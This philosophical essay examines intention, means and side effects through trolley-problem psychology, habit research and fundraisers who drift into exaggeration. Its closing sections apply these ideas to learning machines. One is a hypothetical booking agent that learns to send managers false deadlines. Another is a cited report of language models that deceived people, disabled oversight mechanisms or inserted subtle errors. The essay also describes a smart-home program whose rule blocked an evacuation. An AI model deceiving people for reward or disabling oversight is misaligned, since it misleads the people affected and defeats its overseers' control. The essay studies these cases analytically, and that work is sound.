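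The theory has two sets of rules. We use the first, which is nonmoral, to infer people's goals from their behavior. If a man in front of a soda machine reaches for his back pocket, we infer that he is getting money to buy a drink and is probably thirsty. Under these rules, a means counts as a goal in its own right, much as it did for Aquinas. The second set consists of moral rules. One forbids killing as a goal, and another permits killing that is foreseen but not a goal, if it is necessary to save more lives. Because a means counts as a goal, the rule against killing as a goal also forbids killing as a means.

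This would explain why people's judgments vary so little between groups and why people struggle to justify them. Cushman objects that it is hard to see why natural selection would favor such a rule, since the same people die and survive whether the killing is a means or a side effect. Cushman also objects that a ban should produce a sharp boundary, whereas the ratings shift only slightly.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a small average difference can come from a few people following a firm rule. If one person in twenty moved from 1 to 7 and everyone else rated both cases the same, the average would rise by 0.3. To show that the distinction instead shifts everyone's judgment slightly, Cushman would need the distribution of individual answers. However, a rule that only a few people follow would not look much like a universal grammar.

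Cushman and Young's two-step account treats the harsher judgment of planned harm as a by-product of how people judge intention. Cushman argues that people attend to intention because it helps them recognize who is dangerous. A dangerous person wants to hurt others, or is willing to do things that he believes will hurt them. Suppose a man locks a meat freezer for the weekend, knowing that his uncle is inside. He is plainly dangerous, even though his uncle's death is no part of his plan. People who want or expect harm often plan it too, so we come to regard planned harm as the typical kind of intentional harm, and we condemn it a little more even when we learn nothing new about the danger from the plan.

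The weak point in Cushman's argument is his claim that the plan tells us nothing new. He thinks that someone who believes he will cause harm, but does not desire it, is as likely to do harm again whether the harm was his means or a side effect. That is doubtful in the case of the bombers, since only the terror bomber would follow the children to another building. A community trying to predict what people will do next therefore has good reason to notice which harms are part of their plans.

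### Aversions that attach to actions and subgoals

The by-product account also fails to explain why personal force matters so much more when the harm is a means. Greene and his colleagues proposed that the brain has a mechanism that checks a person's plan before he acts and sounds an alarm if the steps he intends to take, or the movements they require, include harming someone. A side effect is not a step in the plan, so the mechanism misses it, and it is left to slower reasoning about good and bad consequences. To explain why we also condemn other people who push, Cushman suggests that we imagine doing it ourselves and judge the act by how it would feel.

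Cushman has since tried to explain the alarm as a product of learning. He proposes that it comes from habitual control, which selects actions by their past rewards. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then fed them until they had no interest in eating. Back in the box, under some conditions, the rats kept pressing the lever but left the food uneaten, because pressing had acquired a value of its own. Cushman suggests that pushing people acquires a negative value in the same way, because it has usually led to tears or punishment, and that this value remains even when a push would save five lives.

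Cushman extends this account from pushing to means in general by arguing that people also learn the value of *subgoals*. Someone who wants a sandwich thinks of getting bread, without considering every possible next step, because choosing that subgoal has worked before. Choosing the subgoal "harm a person" has usually turned out badly, so people become averse to choosing it. The plan in the footbridge case includes this subgoal, while the subgoal in the switch case is to divert a trolley, which has no history of turning out badly.

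If this is right, the effect should not be limited to morality. Cushman mentions preliminary, unpublished results in which people were more reluctant to do something disgusting to themselves as a means than to accept it as a side effect. His example is smearing animal feces on one's body to deter a hungry wolf. Neither moral grammar nor the ascription of intention would predict that reluctance, but the evidence is too slight to decide between the theories.

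### Ayars's three objections

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) raises three objections to this proposal. The first is that an aversion is not a moral judgment. If an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers at the café where Sam has coffee every morning, Sam may dread cafés for the rest of his life, but he will not think that other people do wrong by going to them. Volunteers in one of Cushman's experiments showed physical signs of distress when they smacked a doll against a table or pointed a fake gun at an experimenter, but presumably none of them thought these acts were wrong.

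One study gives Cushman's theory some support. People who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several. Being upset by harmful outcomes, such as a football player's broken leg, did not predict this. Ayars replies that a strong commitment to rules against harming people could produce both the squeamishness and the condemnation. She suggests that people condemn the push both because it breaks such a rule and because they find it aversive. This is plausible, but if people also need a rule, Cushman's theory loses much of its appeal, because it was meant to explain moral judgments without one.

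Ayars next objects that people with different experiences of force should judge the footbridge case differently, but apparently do not. About 90 percent of people say that pushing is impermissible, and children as young as three condemn it. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so they have had more chances to learn that it ends badly. Yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in cases like the footbridge. Verdicts also hardly vary between cultures and social classes, although exposure to violence does. Cushman could answer that very little experience is enough and that nearly every child has it. Ayars accepts that this would explain the agreement, but says that it needs evidence. She also doubts that people would think better of someone who toppled the man with a very light nudge, although light nudges rarely hurt anyone.

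Her third objection is that Cushman draws the wrong comparison between means and side effects. Cushman compares the subgoal of harming a person with the subgoal of diverting a trolley, and the first obviously has the worse history. But the person at the switch also knows that he will harm someone, so the comparison should be between harm people have intended and harm they have knowingly caused without intending it. It is not obvious that intended harm has had worse results.

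One could repair the theory by limiting this kind of learning to what people aim at. But Cushman and his co-authors have said elsewhere that an aversion can attach to actions defined by their foreseen consequences. An experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris showed that people learn values for goals such as reaching a blue screen, but the participants also foresaw reaching it, so the result fits either view. Ayars adds that a creature that learned only from intended results would be badly designed. After touching a fire on purpose, it would be no more reluctant than before to reach into the flames for fallen food.

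The other repair would be to show that intended harm has brought worse consequences than harm that was only foreseen. The victim suffers just as much either way, so the difference would have to lie in punishment. Ayars thinks adults rarely excuse a harm because it was only foreseen. A child who grabs something from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, gets into trouble too. This is a good point, but the theory may not need a large difference in punishment. The effect to explain is only about 0.3 points, and a slight difference in how often or how harshly adults punish the two kinds of harm might be enough to produce it. Nobody seems to have measured that difference. Ayars does not regard any of her objections as decisive.

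*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) offers an explanation that largely avoids the third objection. When people think through the consequences of an option, they tend to break off a line of thought on reaching something unpleasant. This "pruning" reduces the weight of everything on that branch. For example, five people could be saved from a trolley either by dropping a large man through a trapdoor to stop it or by diverting it onto a side track where he is standing. If each life counts as 1, both options are worth 5 − 1 = 4 without pruning. If pruning halves the weight of a branch, the side track is worth 5 − ½ = 4½, because the rescue is on a different branch from the death. The trapdoor is worth only ½ × (5 − 1) = 2, because the rescue comes after the death on the same branch.

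Pruning does not require people to have learned to fear intended harm more than foreseen harm. But Crockett's evidence for pruning comes from non-moral decisions, and her application of it to trolley problems is a hypothesis.

### Whether an explanation can discredit the distinction

Cushman thinks that most of these theories count against the doctrine of double effect, because they explain people's intuitions by general features of the mind that philosophers are unlikely to endorse as morally relevant. He concludes that the doctrine "looks like a psychological mistake". He grants that a by-product of evolution might still happen to match a moral truth. But philosophers have defended the doctrine largely by appealing to intuitions about cases, and he thinks they now need to explain why anyone should trust those intuitions.

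Training in philosophy does not seem to make these judgments more trustworthy. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 300 philosophers with 900 academics in other fields. The order in which participants saw cases such as the switch and the push affected both groups' judgments, and philosophers' at least as much as the others'. The effect was strongest among philosophers with doctorates who specialized in ethics. The order also changed how likely the philosophers were to endorse double effect afterward. This is a problem for the doctrine's defenders and also for critics such as Thomson, whose argument from the loop depends on judging it in light of an earlier case.

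How much an explanation of these judgments weakens the case for double effect depends on what people are thought to be responding to. If pushing the man off the footbridge seems terrible largely because of the shove, the example supports double effect less than it appeared to, since hardly anyone thinks that muscular effort makes a killing much worse. The two-step account is less damaging, because on that account people judge harm used as a means more severely because they see it as more intentional, which is close to what the doctrine's defenders believe. It doesn't settle whether intention *should* matter, which was already in dispute.

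If people prune, as Crockett proposes, they undervalue the five lives in the trapdoor case and also neglect the man on the side track. Correcting this mistake would make them more tolerant of harm as a means and less tolerant of harm as a side effect. If the same is true in war, people may forgive tactical bombing too easily.

None of these findings refutes the arguments of Nagel or Quinn, who defend the distinction with reasons other than reports of intuition. The findings do weaken McMahan's appeal to firm convictions. Psychologists have at least begun to explain those convictions without assuming that they are true, and the convictions seem less firm than he supposed in cases without a shove.

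### The same questions put to language models

Researchers have begun to give similar stories to language models. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families for the Knobe effect. It used 80 stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. Each model rated 283 times, from 0 to 10, how intentional the effect was. Before they were fine-tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences, the models rated harmful effects only 0.06 to 0.51 points higher than beneficial ones. After fine-tuning, the gap was 1.60 for Llama, 1.67 for Mistral and 3.83 for Gemma. An earlier study of 22 people, using some of the same stories, found a gap of 3.15.

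*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 90 dilemmas, in which models choose an action. All ten of the small and medium-sized models tested threw the switch in more than 90 percent of runs. Nine of the ten refused to push the man in more than half of runs, even when the instructions ranked reducing the number of people harmed above everything else. As in the early human studies, the push differs from the switch in physical contact as well as in using the victim, so the result does not show which difference the models respond to. Trolley problems are also so common in print that the models may have been repeating familiar answers.

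Both studies measure models' judgments about stories. A model that rates a character's killing as intentional is classifying the character's action, and a model that declines to push is answering a written question. Singh and colleagues describe their result as a behavioral profile, not direct evidence of a moral hierarchy inside the models. Neither study tested whether a model has ends of its own or adopts means to reach them.

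## Means that people learned without choosing them

The shop assistant who slipped into exaggerating may not know why she does it, whereas the pilots, the potholers and the man at the pump all know what they are doing and why. Suppose Harriet, Colin and Denise telephone former patients to raise money for a hospital. Their original script said, accurately, that the hospital hoped to replace an aging scanner the next year. Their wording varied a little from call to call, and the more alarming calls brought in more donations. Two years later, all three falsely say that the scanner could fail any day and that the hospital needs the money this week.

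Harriet noticed the pattern early on. She now raises the alarm deliberately and knows fairly well which donors it works on, so her exaggeration began as a learned means and became a chosen one. Colin says the words without thinking when somebody picks up the phone, but if a colleague interrupts to ask why he said "this week", he immediately answers that people put it off otherwise. Denise is startled when her manager plays her a recording. She agrees that the scanner is in no danger, and can only suggest that this must be how she talks on the phone. Donations shaped her calls just as they shaped Colin's, but she never connected them with what she says.

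When someone does something *because* it serves an end, "because" can refer to their reason for doing it or only to a cause. Harriet and Colin's reason for exaggerating is that it brings in money. Denise exaggerates out of habit, and the money is only a cause, in that she would not have picked up the habit without it.

### Purpose without deliberation

Aristotle argues in *Physics* that something can happen for a purpose without anyone deliberating about it. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without inquiry or deliberation, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He thinks it absurd to deny a purpose just because we do not see the agent deliberate. He adds that "art does not deliberate", and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature.

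The remark about art is puzzling because shipbuilders and doctors do deliberate. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, takes Aristotle to mean that the craft does not deliberate, although a craftsman may. On her reading, the craft explains why the steps of the work serve a purpose. This fits Harriet's case, since her skill can direct a call while she thinks about lunch. But Coope doubts that Aristotle can give a similar account of intentional actions that do not involve a craft.

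Aristotle also considers an objection that fits Denise's case. Rain does not fall in order to make the corn grow, so perhaps teeth do not grow in order to cut and grind food. Perhaps animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the others perished. Aristotle replies that everything happens either by coincidence or for an end. Since teeth nearly always come up in the same useful way, he rules out coincidence. Denise's calls show a third possibility. Her exaggeration is too regular to be a coincidence, but nobody introduced it in order to raise money. Her phrases varied, and those that donors rewarded persisted.

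Denise's exaggeration can be described as "for" donations, as a web is for catching flies, without being something she intends. Aquinas draws this distinction in *Of Intention*, where he asks whether animals intend anything. He writes that to intend is to tend toward something, which both a mover and the thing it moves do. An arrow tends toward the target because an archer sends it there, and animals tend toward their ends because natural instinct moves them. In the proper sense, however, intending means directing a movement to an end, which takes reason. An animal looking for food does not think that its movements will get it food. Aquinas adds that people know what they intend, even if they do not know what will come of it.

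Denise can reason, but her exaggeration is more like an arrow's flight, because she directs her calls to raising money without directing the exaggeration to it. Someone else might direct it, as an archer directs an arrow, since Aquinas also says that a person in authority moves others by command to what he intends. Her manager intends the exaggeration if he designed a bonus scheme to make callers exaggerate. If he merely paid by results and never listened to a call, nobody intends it.

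Formichelli (2009), in *Aristotle's Theory of Prohairesis and Its Significance for Accounts of Human Action*, finds a broader view of intention in Aristotle. On this view, *prohairesis*, or choice, is a desire that results from deliberation, but appetite and anger are also forms of intention, and animals have them too. This makes it easier to say that Colin intends to exaggerate, since he wants donors to hurry and need not have deliberated. It does not obviously help with Denise, because she wants donations but nothing suggests that she wants to alarm anybody.

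### Testing whether an action depends on its result

Experiments can now partly test whether animals act on expectations of what their movements will achieve. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the food they had earned and the rest averse to the free food. They did this by giving each rat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes illness.

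The rats then had another chance to press the lever, which no longer delivered anything, so they could not learn to stop by pressing and receiving the food they now disliked. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. A general reluctance to press after being ill cannot explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion. The rats' pressing still depended on the value of the food it had earned them.

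According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, an animal passes this *outcome-devaluation test* only if it knows that the action produces the outcome and can use the outcome's present value to decide whether to act. Both are marks of planned control. The overfed rats that Cushman mentions failed the test because they kept pressing. Rats tend to fail it after extensive training, but long practice does not always produce a habit. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, actions in many studies remained sensitive to the value of their outcomes even after extensive training.

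The moderately trained rats are awkward for Aquinas's view because they behaved as if they expected pressing to get them food. He could answer that directing a means to an end takes more than this expectation, but it is no longer safe to assume that animals lack the expectation.

Putting an animal off a reward can also affect some steps toward it and not others. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. The rats then received lithium chloride, which made them ill. Half received it immediately, and half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but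 the first action just as much. In a second experiment, the first action declined if the rats had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. Apparently they had to discover that they disliked it before they did less of the first action.

The hospital could run a rough version of the test by announcing that the appeal has reached its target and that it will return any further gifts, but asking callers to finish the day's calls to keep in touch with former patients. Harriet would stop exaggerating, since she would gain nothing from it. If Colin still tells people that the scanner could fail any day, habit controls his exaggeration, although he can explain what it used to achieve. The test shows what controls the callers' conduct now, but Colin and Denise differ in what they know about their conduct, so the test does not separate them. Denise might even stop exaggerating, if her speech responds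 to the value of donations without her being aware of it.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Researchers have had trouble producing the same habits in people that they produce in rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practiced for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while people who had practiced for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to create habits through long practice and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 practice trials and the other 99. The experimenters then disconnected the stimulator on one wrist and told the students they had done so. The students who had practiced longer were no more likely than the others to press the pedal that was now useless.

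Two later teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that extra practice made no difference. But most of their participants kept responding for the unwanted snack even after one day of practice, so both teams proposed that people had formed habits almost at once. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. The researchers replaced the snacks with money, so that one outcome became a loss. Among the 107 students in the analysis, the amount of practice again had no effect, and most avoided the loss. Those who seemed to be acting from habit were more likely not to have understood that the outcome had changed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which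 responding prevents the reward, and also failed to detect habits from longer practice.

People may still have such habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants respond habitually when they have to hurry but act on their goals when they have more time. A telephone conversation is closer to the hurried condition. Still, the experiments are a reason to be careful with "force of habit" as an excuse. If Colin keeps exaggerating after the appeal has closed, the reason may be habit, or he may still enjoy beating Harriet's total.

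Lockwood and colleagues found that people relied more on habitual control when learning to avoid shocks to a stranger than when learning to avoid shocks to themselves. On a scale from 0 (entirely habitual) to 1 (entirely planned), their choices averaged 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves. Such habits may help people avoid hurting each other, but they can form only if the person learns who was hurt, as the participants did. Denise hears donors agree to give, but she doesn't hear from the pensioner who postponed a boiler repair because he thought the scanner was about to fail.

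### Whether habitual acts are done for reasons

In *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, Kalis and Ometto (2019) describe a runner who reaches for her running shoes at nine every morning without thinking, and may do so even on the day after she injures her knee. They also retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. Psychologists describe such habits as responses to cues rather than to current goals. Many philosophers hold that someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action. If the reason must cause the action through deliberation, habitual acts are not done for reasons, even when they are useful.

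In *Habits in Action*, Pollard (2002) defines a habitual action as one that a person repeats, performs automatically, and is responsible for because it is under their control. He accepts that many such actions are not done for reasons, but denies that this makes them irrational. In *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), he points out that people often explain an action by the pattern it belongs to. For example, someone puts the kettle on through force of habit, or misses a turning because she drove straight on as usual. "She always talks like that" is an explanation of this kind, and it is true of Denise. But it does not explain why she talks that way rather than another, and the answer involves the donations.

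Felletti also denies that intentions cause habitual actions, but holds that these actions stay connected to the goals behind the habit. On this view, the donations can be part of the explanation of Denise's calls. But the connection is too loose to show that she intends to exaggerate. Suppose a few early donors happened to say yes just after she cleared her throat, and she now clears it on every call. Clearing her throat has never raised any money, yet the goal of raising money is behind that habit too.

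Peter Railton, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that people can act for reasons without deliberating. Railton's examples include a jazz musician improvising and a skilled basketball player. According to Kalis and Ometto, these philosophers think that a person acts for a reason when a mental state that makes sense of the action also causes it in the right way, even if she is unaware of that state. Arpaly says such an action results from the agent's awareness of what is good about it, though she cannot use that awareness in deliberation at the time. On this view, Denise might be exaggerating because it brings in money, without knowing that this is her reason.

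Kalis and Ometto object that it is hard to justify assuming that an unconscious mental state exists. The devaluation test offers a partial answer. If Denise stopped exaggerating as soon as donations became worthless, before she could learn anything from further calls, that would be some evidence that she had been exaggerating for the money. If she carried on, that would be some evidence that the donations had merely left her with a habit.

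Their second objection concerns what it means for a mental state to cause an action "in the right way". Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he does not let go for a reason. Philosophers usually exclude such cases by requiring that the agent reason about what to do or be aware of his reason as a reason. Kalis and Ometto point out that Railton and Arpaly cannot easily adopt this requirement, because they want to count some actions that involve neither as done for reasons. This difficulty remains even if a devaluation test shows that Denise's exaggeration depends on the value of the money.

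Their own solution is to reject two assumptions, that practical reasoning must come before the action and that awareness of a reason must be at the front of one's mind. A cook who reaches for another onion while making risotto knows why she is reaching, although she did not plan the movement. They treat this knowledge as part of the action, lasting as long as the action does. The runner with the injured knee also knows that she is reaching for her shoes in order to run, and her surprise comes from remembering the injury.

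This is a good account of Colin, who knows throughout the call what the exaggeration is for. Kalis and Ometto make it conditional on the merits of Anscombe's approach, and it shares a problem with that approach. Suppose that Denise, embarrassed by the recording, says that people put it off otherwise. Colin gives the same answer, but Denise may only be guessing, as an outsider could. Kalis and Ometto hold that people can be wrong about the causes of their actions, but not about how their own actions fit together as means and ends, because what someone does intentionally depends on what she takes herself to be doing. On this view, it is hard to say that Denise is guessing. Looking at the calls may help, because if Colin exaggerates to stop people from putting it off, he has no need to exaggerate to someone who is already reading out her card number.

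### Four tests applied to the fundraisers

Kalis and Ometto apply Anscombe's "Why?" to habits in general. The claims here about the fundraisers are inferences from her test and three others: Bratman's planning roles, Nagel's idea of guidance by an evil, and the judgment of an act by its object. All four show that Harriet intends to mislead donors. She can say why she does it. She plans around the false belief she creates. For instance, she makes sure that donors do not receive the hospital's newsletter, which gives the true timetable, before she calls. When a donor starts to doubt her, she says something stronger. The act she directly chooses is deceiving someone, and the good end does not excuse it.

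Colin also passes Anscombe's test, since he has an answer whenever somebody interrupts him. Denise's case depends on how much she notices. If she has no idea that she is exaggerating, the question "Why?" does not apply to her exaggeration, just as it did not apply to the sawing of Smith's plank. If she notices but says she does it for no particular reason, Anscombe accepts that as an answer, so Denise would be exaggerating intentionally, but not as a means to anything.

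Bratman's roles are harder to apply to Colin because he plans very little within a call, but they can be applied to what he does between calls. If he objects when the hospital proposes to mail out the true timetable, or puts "this week" into a script for new staff, he is planning around the exaggeration and intends it. If he does neither, he may be exaggerating intentionally without a separate intention to exaggerate, a possibility Bratman allows. Denise's plans include a lot about raising money but nothing about exaggerating, so by this test she does not intend to exaggerate.

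Nagel's idea of guidance does not require deliberation. When a donor says that the scanner can wait, Colin says something more alarming, adjusting his response to produce the false belief. Denise may do the same because donors have often given after she answered their doubts with something alarming. She could be aiming at their alarm without knowing it, or she could just have a stock response to doubt. We could test this by having her talk to a donor on whom the stock response wouldn't work, such as a nurse who used the scanner that morning. If Denise is guided by the donor's alarm, she would look for another way to produce it, as the man in Nagel's example would try the child's other arm. If she just has a stock response, she would repeat it or give up.

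Even if Denise found another way, Nagel's *explanation* of what is wrong would be hard to apply to her case. It depends on how the act looks to the person doing it, and Denise does not see anyone's alarm as a reason for anything.

The judgment by object depends on what the callers choose to say, not on what they hope to gain by it. If Colin knows as he speaks that the scanner is in no danger, he is telling a falsehood to someone who trusts him, even if he did not deliberate. The same is true of Denise if she knows that her words are false, even if she cannot say what they are for. If she does not notice that they are false, she has chosen only to describe the hospital's needs, and the object of her act is innocent. There may still be a fault in the circumstances, because she took too little care about whether her words were true.

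If Denise notices nothing, she is therefore a difficult case for double effect. She neither intends the donors' false belief as a means nor foresees it as a side effect, so she meets the doctrine's conditions on intention only because she has no attitude to the harm. Her calls are still not acceptable, because her donors give money on the same false grounds as Harriet's, and the hospital could have asked for it truthfully. We can judge that nothing justified the exaggeration without knowing which of the three made the call.

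### Tracing blame to how the habit began

Whether Denise deserves blame is a separate question. On a common view, people can be to blame for what they do unknowingly or automatically if it results from something they were to blame for earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have chosen not to drink before driving. Aristotle makes this point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offenses committed while drunk, and argues that people are responsible for their characters because their own actions formed them.

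Colin knows what he is doing and could stop, so on Pollard's definition he is responsible for each call as he makes it, and tracing is unnecessary. Tracing matters for Denise, and a well-known objection to it applies to her. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who noticed at fifteen that rude boys were more successful with girls and worked at becoming rude himself. Years later, rudeness is second nature to him, and he is cruel to employees he has to lay off. Most people blame Jeff, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that he could have foreseen that becoming rude would lead him to treat people badly, and that this is enough.

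That reply may be right about Jeff, but it is a weaker reason to blame Denise, because Jeff set out to become rude and she never set out to exaggerate. Each change in her wording was small, and a reasonable person in her position might never have seen where the changes were leading. We are likely to trace her false claims back to carelessness at most. If the office sent her an accurate summary of the hospital's needs every month and she left it unread, she is to blame for that, and to some extent for the false claims that followed. But she deserves less blame for failing to check what she said than Harriet deserves for deceiving people on purpose.

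If Denise read everything she received and still did not notice the change, tracing may give no reason to blame her. It may instead lead back to her manager, who decided to pay callers according to how much they raised and did not listen to the calls. He can be blamed even if he did not want anyone to exaggerate, because he could have foreseen that paying them this way would reward it.

If Denise decides, after hearing the recording, to leave her calls as they are because the appeal is going so well, the exaggeration becomes a chosen means, as it is for Harriet. If she tries to stop, she may not succeed at once. Kalis and Ometto mention research on "contested" habits, which people try to control even though the response is still automatic. Denise might tape the true date for the new scanner to her phone and still say "any day now" to the first person who hesitates, but she can correct herself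 before the donor hangs up.

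## Intended means in machines that learn

Denise came to exaggerate because donors rewarded it, and developers can produce the same pattern in a machine. Suppose an events company uses an AI system to book hotel function rooms for its clients. The system writes to a hotel, and the manager accepts or declines. The developers train the system by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts its behavior according to a numerical reward. The reward is 1 for each booking and 0 for each refusal.

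### How reward establishes a step nobody specified

During training the system sends many slightly different messages. When a message wins a booking, the training procedure makes the choices that produced it more likely. Some early messages happen to claim falsely that the client needs an answer by five o'clock. Managers who believe this accept more often, so these messages get more reward and become more common. Eventually the system's *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, puts a false deadline in nearly every message.

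The developers never mentioned deadlines, and the reward depended only on bookings, so a booking won by a falsehood counted as much as one won by a good offer. The false deadline is therefore a means the system learned. But this history does not show whether the system now aims to make the manager believe something false or only repeats wording that was rewarded in the past, which was also the difficulty with Denise.

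*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reviews reports of language models that deceived people although nobody had designed or trained them to. In one set of six test scenarios, models from several developers disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their work. The paper concludes that the models developed such behavior "instrumentally", in pursuit of other objectives. That may be true, but a record of what a model did can't establish it alone. We also need to know what makes a step a means, and how to test whether a given step was one.

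### Deleting things from a logical description

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in formal logic so that a computer could check whether an action complies with it. Their program works from a list of statements about the situation, including what the agent intends. It uses a calculation close to the removal test to find out whether one effect is a means to another. It deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer follows from the remaining statements, the first was a means to it.

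Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object. The booking case has this problem because the manager's false belief and the booking both involve her. If we delete every statement about her, the booking disappears, so her belief counts as a means. But her irritation at the message's pushy tone would also count as a means, even if it made her less willing to accept.

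The program checks intentions separately, and an action passes only if the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones. A system that plans with an explicit list of goals could supply this information. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, their method can also check a neural network if the network exposes a few parameters. For the booking system, however, somebody would first have to answer our original question by working out what the system intends from a mass of learned numbers.

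A formal rule about means can also forbid too much. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that followed a version of double effect. When a fire broke out after dark, the program could turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its developers had assigned a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect was a means to a good one, and the program ruled out the evacuation.

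The program had applied an absolute ban on bad means to the electricity bill, whereas a version of the doctrine that weighed harms against benefits would have let everyone out. The developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. That would allow the program to save the household, but the potholers drew a similar distinction between blowing a man to pieces and killing him.

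### Guaranteeing the result

Rather than delete the manager, we can ask what the system would do if her false belief were guaranteed whatever it did. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a definition of intention in 2018 that uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. As Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable in question, the outcome is possible given what the agent does, and no possible outcome would be better for the agent.

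Ward and colleagues object that the 2018 definition gives the wrong result for a program that recommends videos and earns reward when people watch. The program can hold a viewer's attention with addictive videos. It earns even more when a viewer occasionally falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make this happen. Because a sleeping viewer is the best possible outcome, the definition implies that the program intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, and not when addictive videos keep them watching.

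Their own definition starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

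To state this formally, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative policy, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y only if, for some alternative π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y turns out as it would under π

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual choice, π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative, π′, if it got Y regardless. If the right side is at least as large, then getting Y explains why the agent prefers π to π′.

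Suppose the booking system gets a booking with probability 0.9 if it states a false deadline and 0.6 if it makes an honest request that mentions no deadline. Managers always believe the deadline, and some stay late to answer and miss their train.

| What we guarantee | False deadline | Honest request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The manager's false belief | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Her missed train | 0.9 | 0.6 |

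If a colleague has already convinced the manager that she must answer by five, an honest request also succeeds with probability 0.9. The inequality becomes 0.9 ≤ 0.9, which is true, so her false belief is an intended means. If the only guarantee is that she misses her train, an honest request still succeeds with probability 0.6. The inequality is then 0.9 ≤ 0.6, which is false, so the missed train is a side effect.

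The definition also needs a *minimality condition*, which requires that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the inequality. Without it, we could put the false belief and the missed train into Y together, and the missed train would count as intended only because the belief made the inequality hold. The belief satisfies the inequality by itself, so the condition excludes the missed train from Y.

The definition uses sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits alone would make her give. She intends all three, but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

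Minimality applies to circumstances as well as outcomes, which has an odd result here. Suppose that of every ten managers, six would accept either request, three would accept only if they believed in the deadline, and one would refuse both. Guaranteeing the false belief in just those three is enough to raise the honest request's success rate to 0.9, the same as the false one's. The definition therefore implies that the system intentionally deceives only those three, although it sends all ten the same falsehood and cannot tell them apart. This part of the condition usefully excludes luck, as in the case of the viewer who falls asleep. But a swindler surely intends to deceive even a victim who turns out to have no money. Similarly, it seems more natural to say that the system intends every manager to believe in the deadline, because the belief might affect that manager's answer.

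The definition also has consequences for the closeness problem. It implies that the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths, as Delaney also held, even though he only needs them to seem dead. If they were going to die while he stayed at home, the enemy would see the bodies and surrender, so he would have no reason to bomb them. But the definition also implies that the potholers do not intend the fat man's death. If he were certain to die without any dynamite, his body would still block the cave, and the others would still need the dynamite to avoid drowning. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that they do not intend his death will need a broader account of what counts as a means, such as McMahan's.

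### Inferring intention from behavior

The inequality refers to what the agent believes and values, which outsiders usually cannot observe in a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the outcome meets the minimality condition, the agent intended that outcome. (Outcome devaluation is a relative of this test, but it spoils the result instead of supplying it.)

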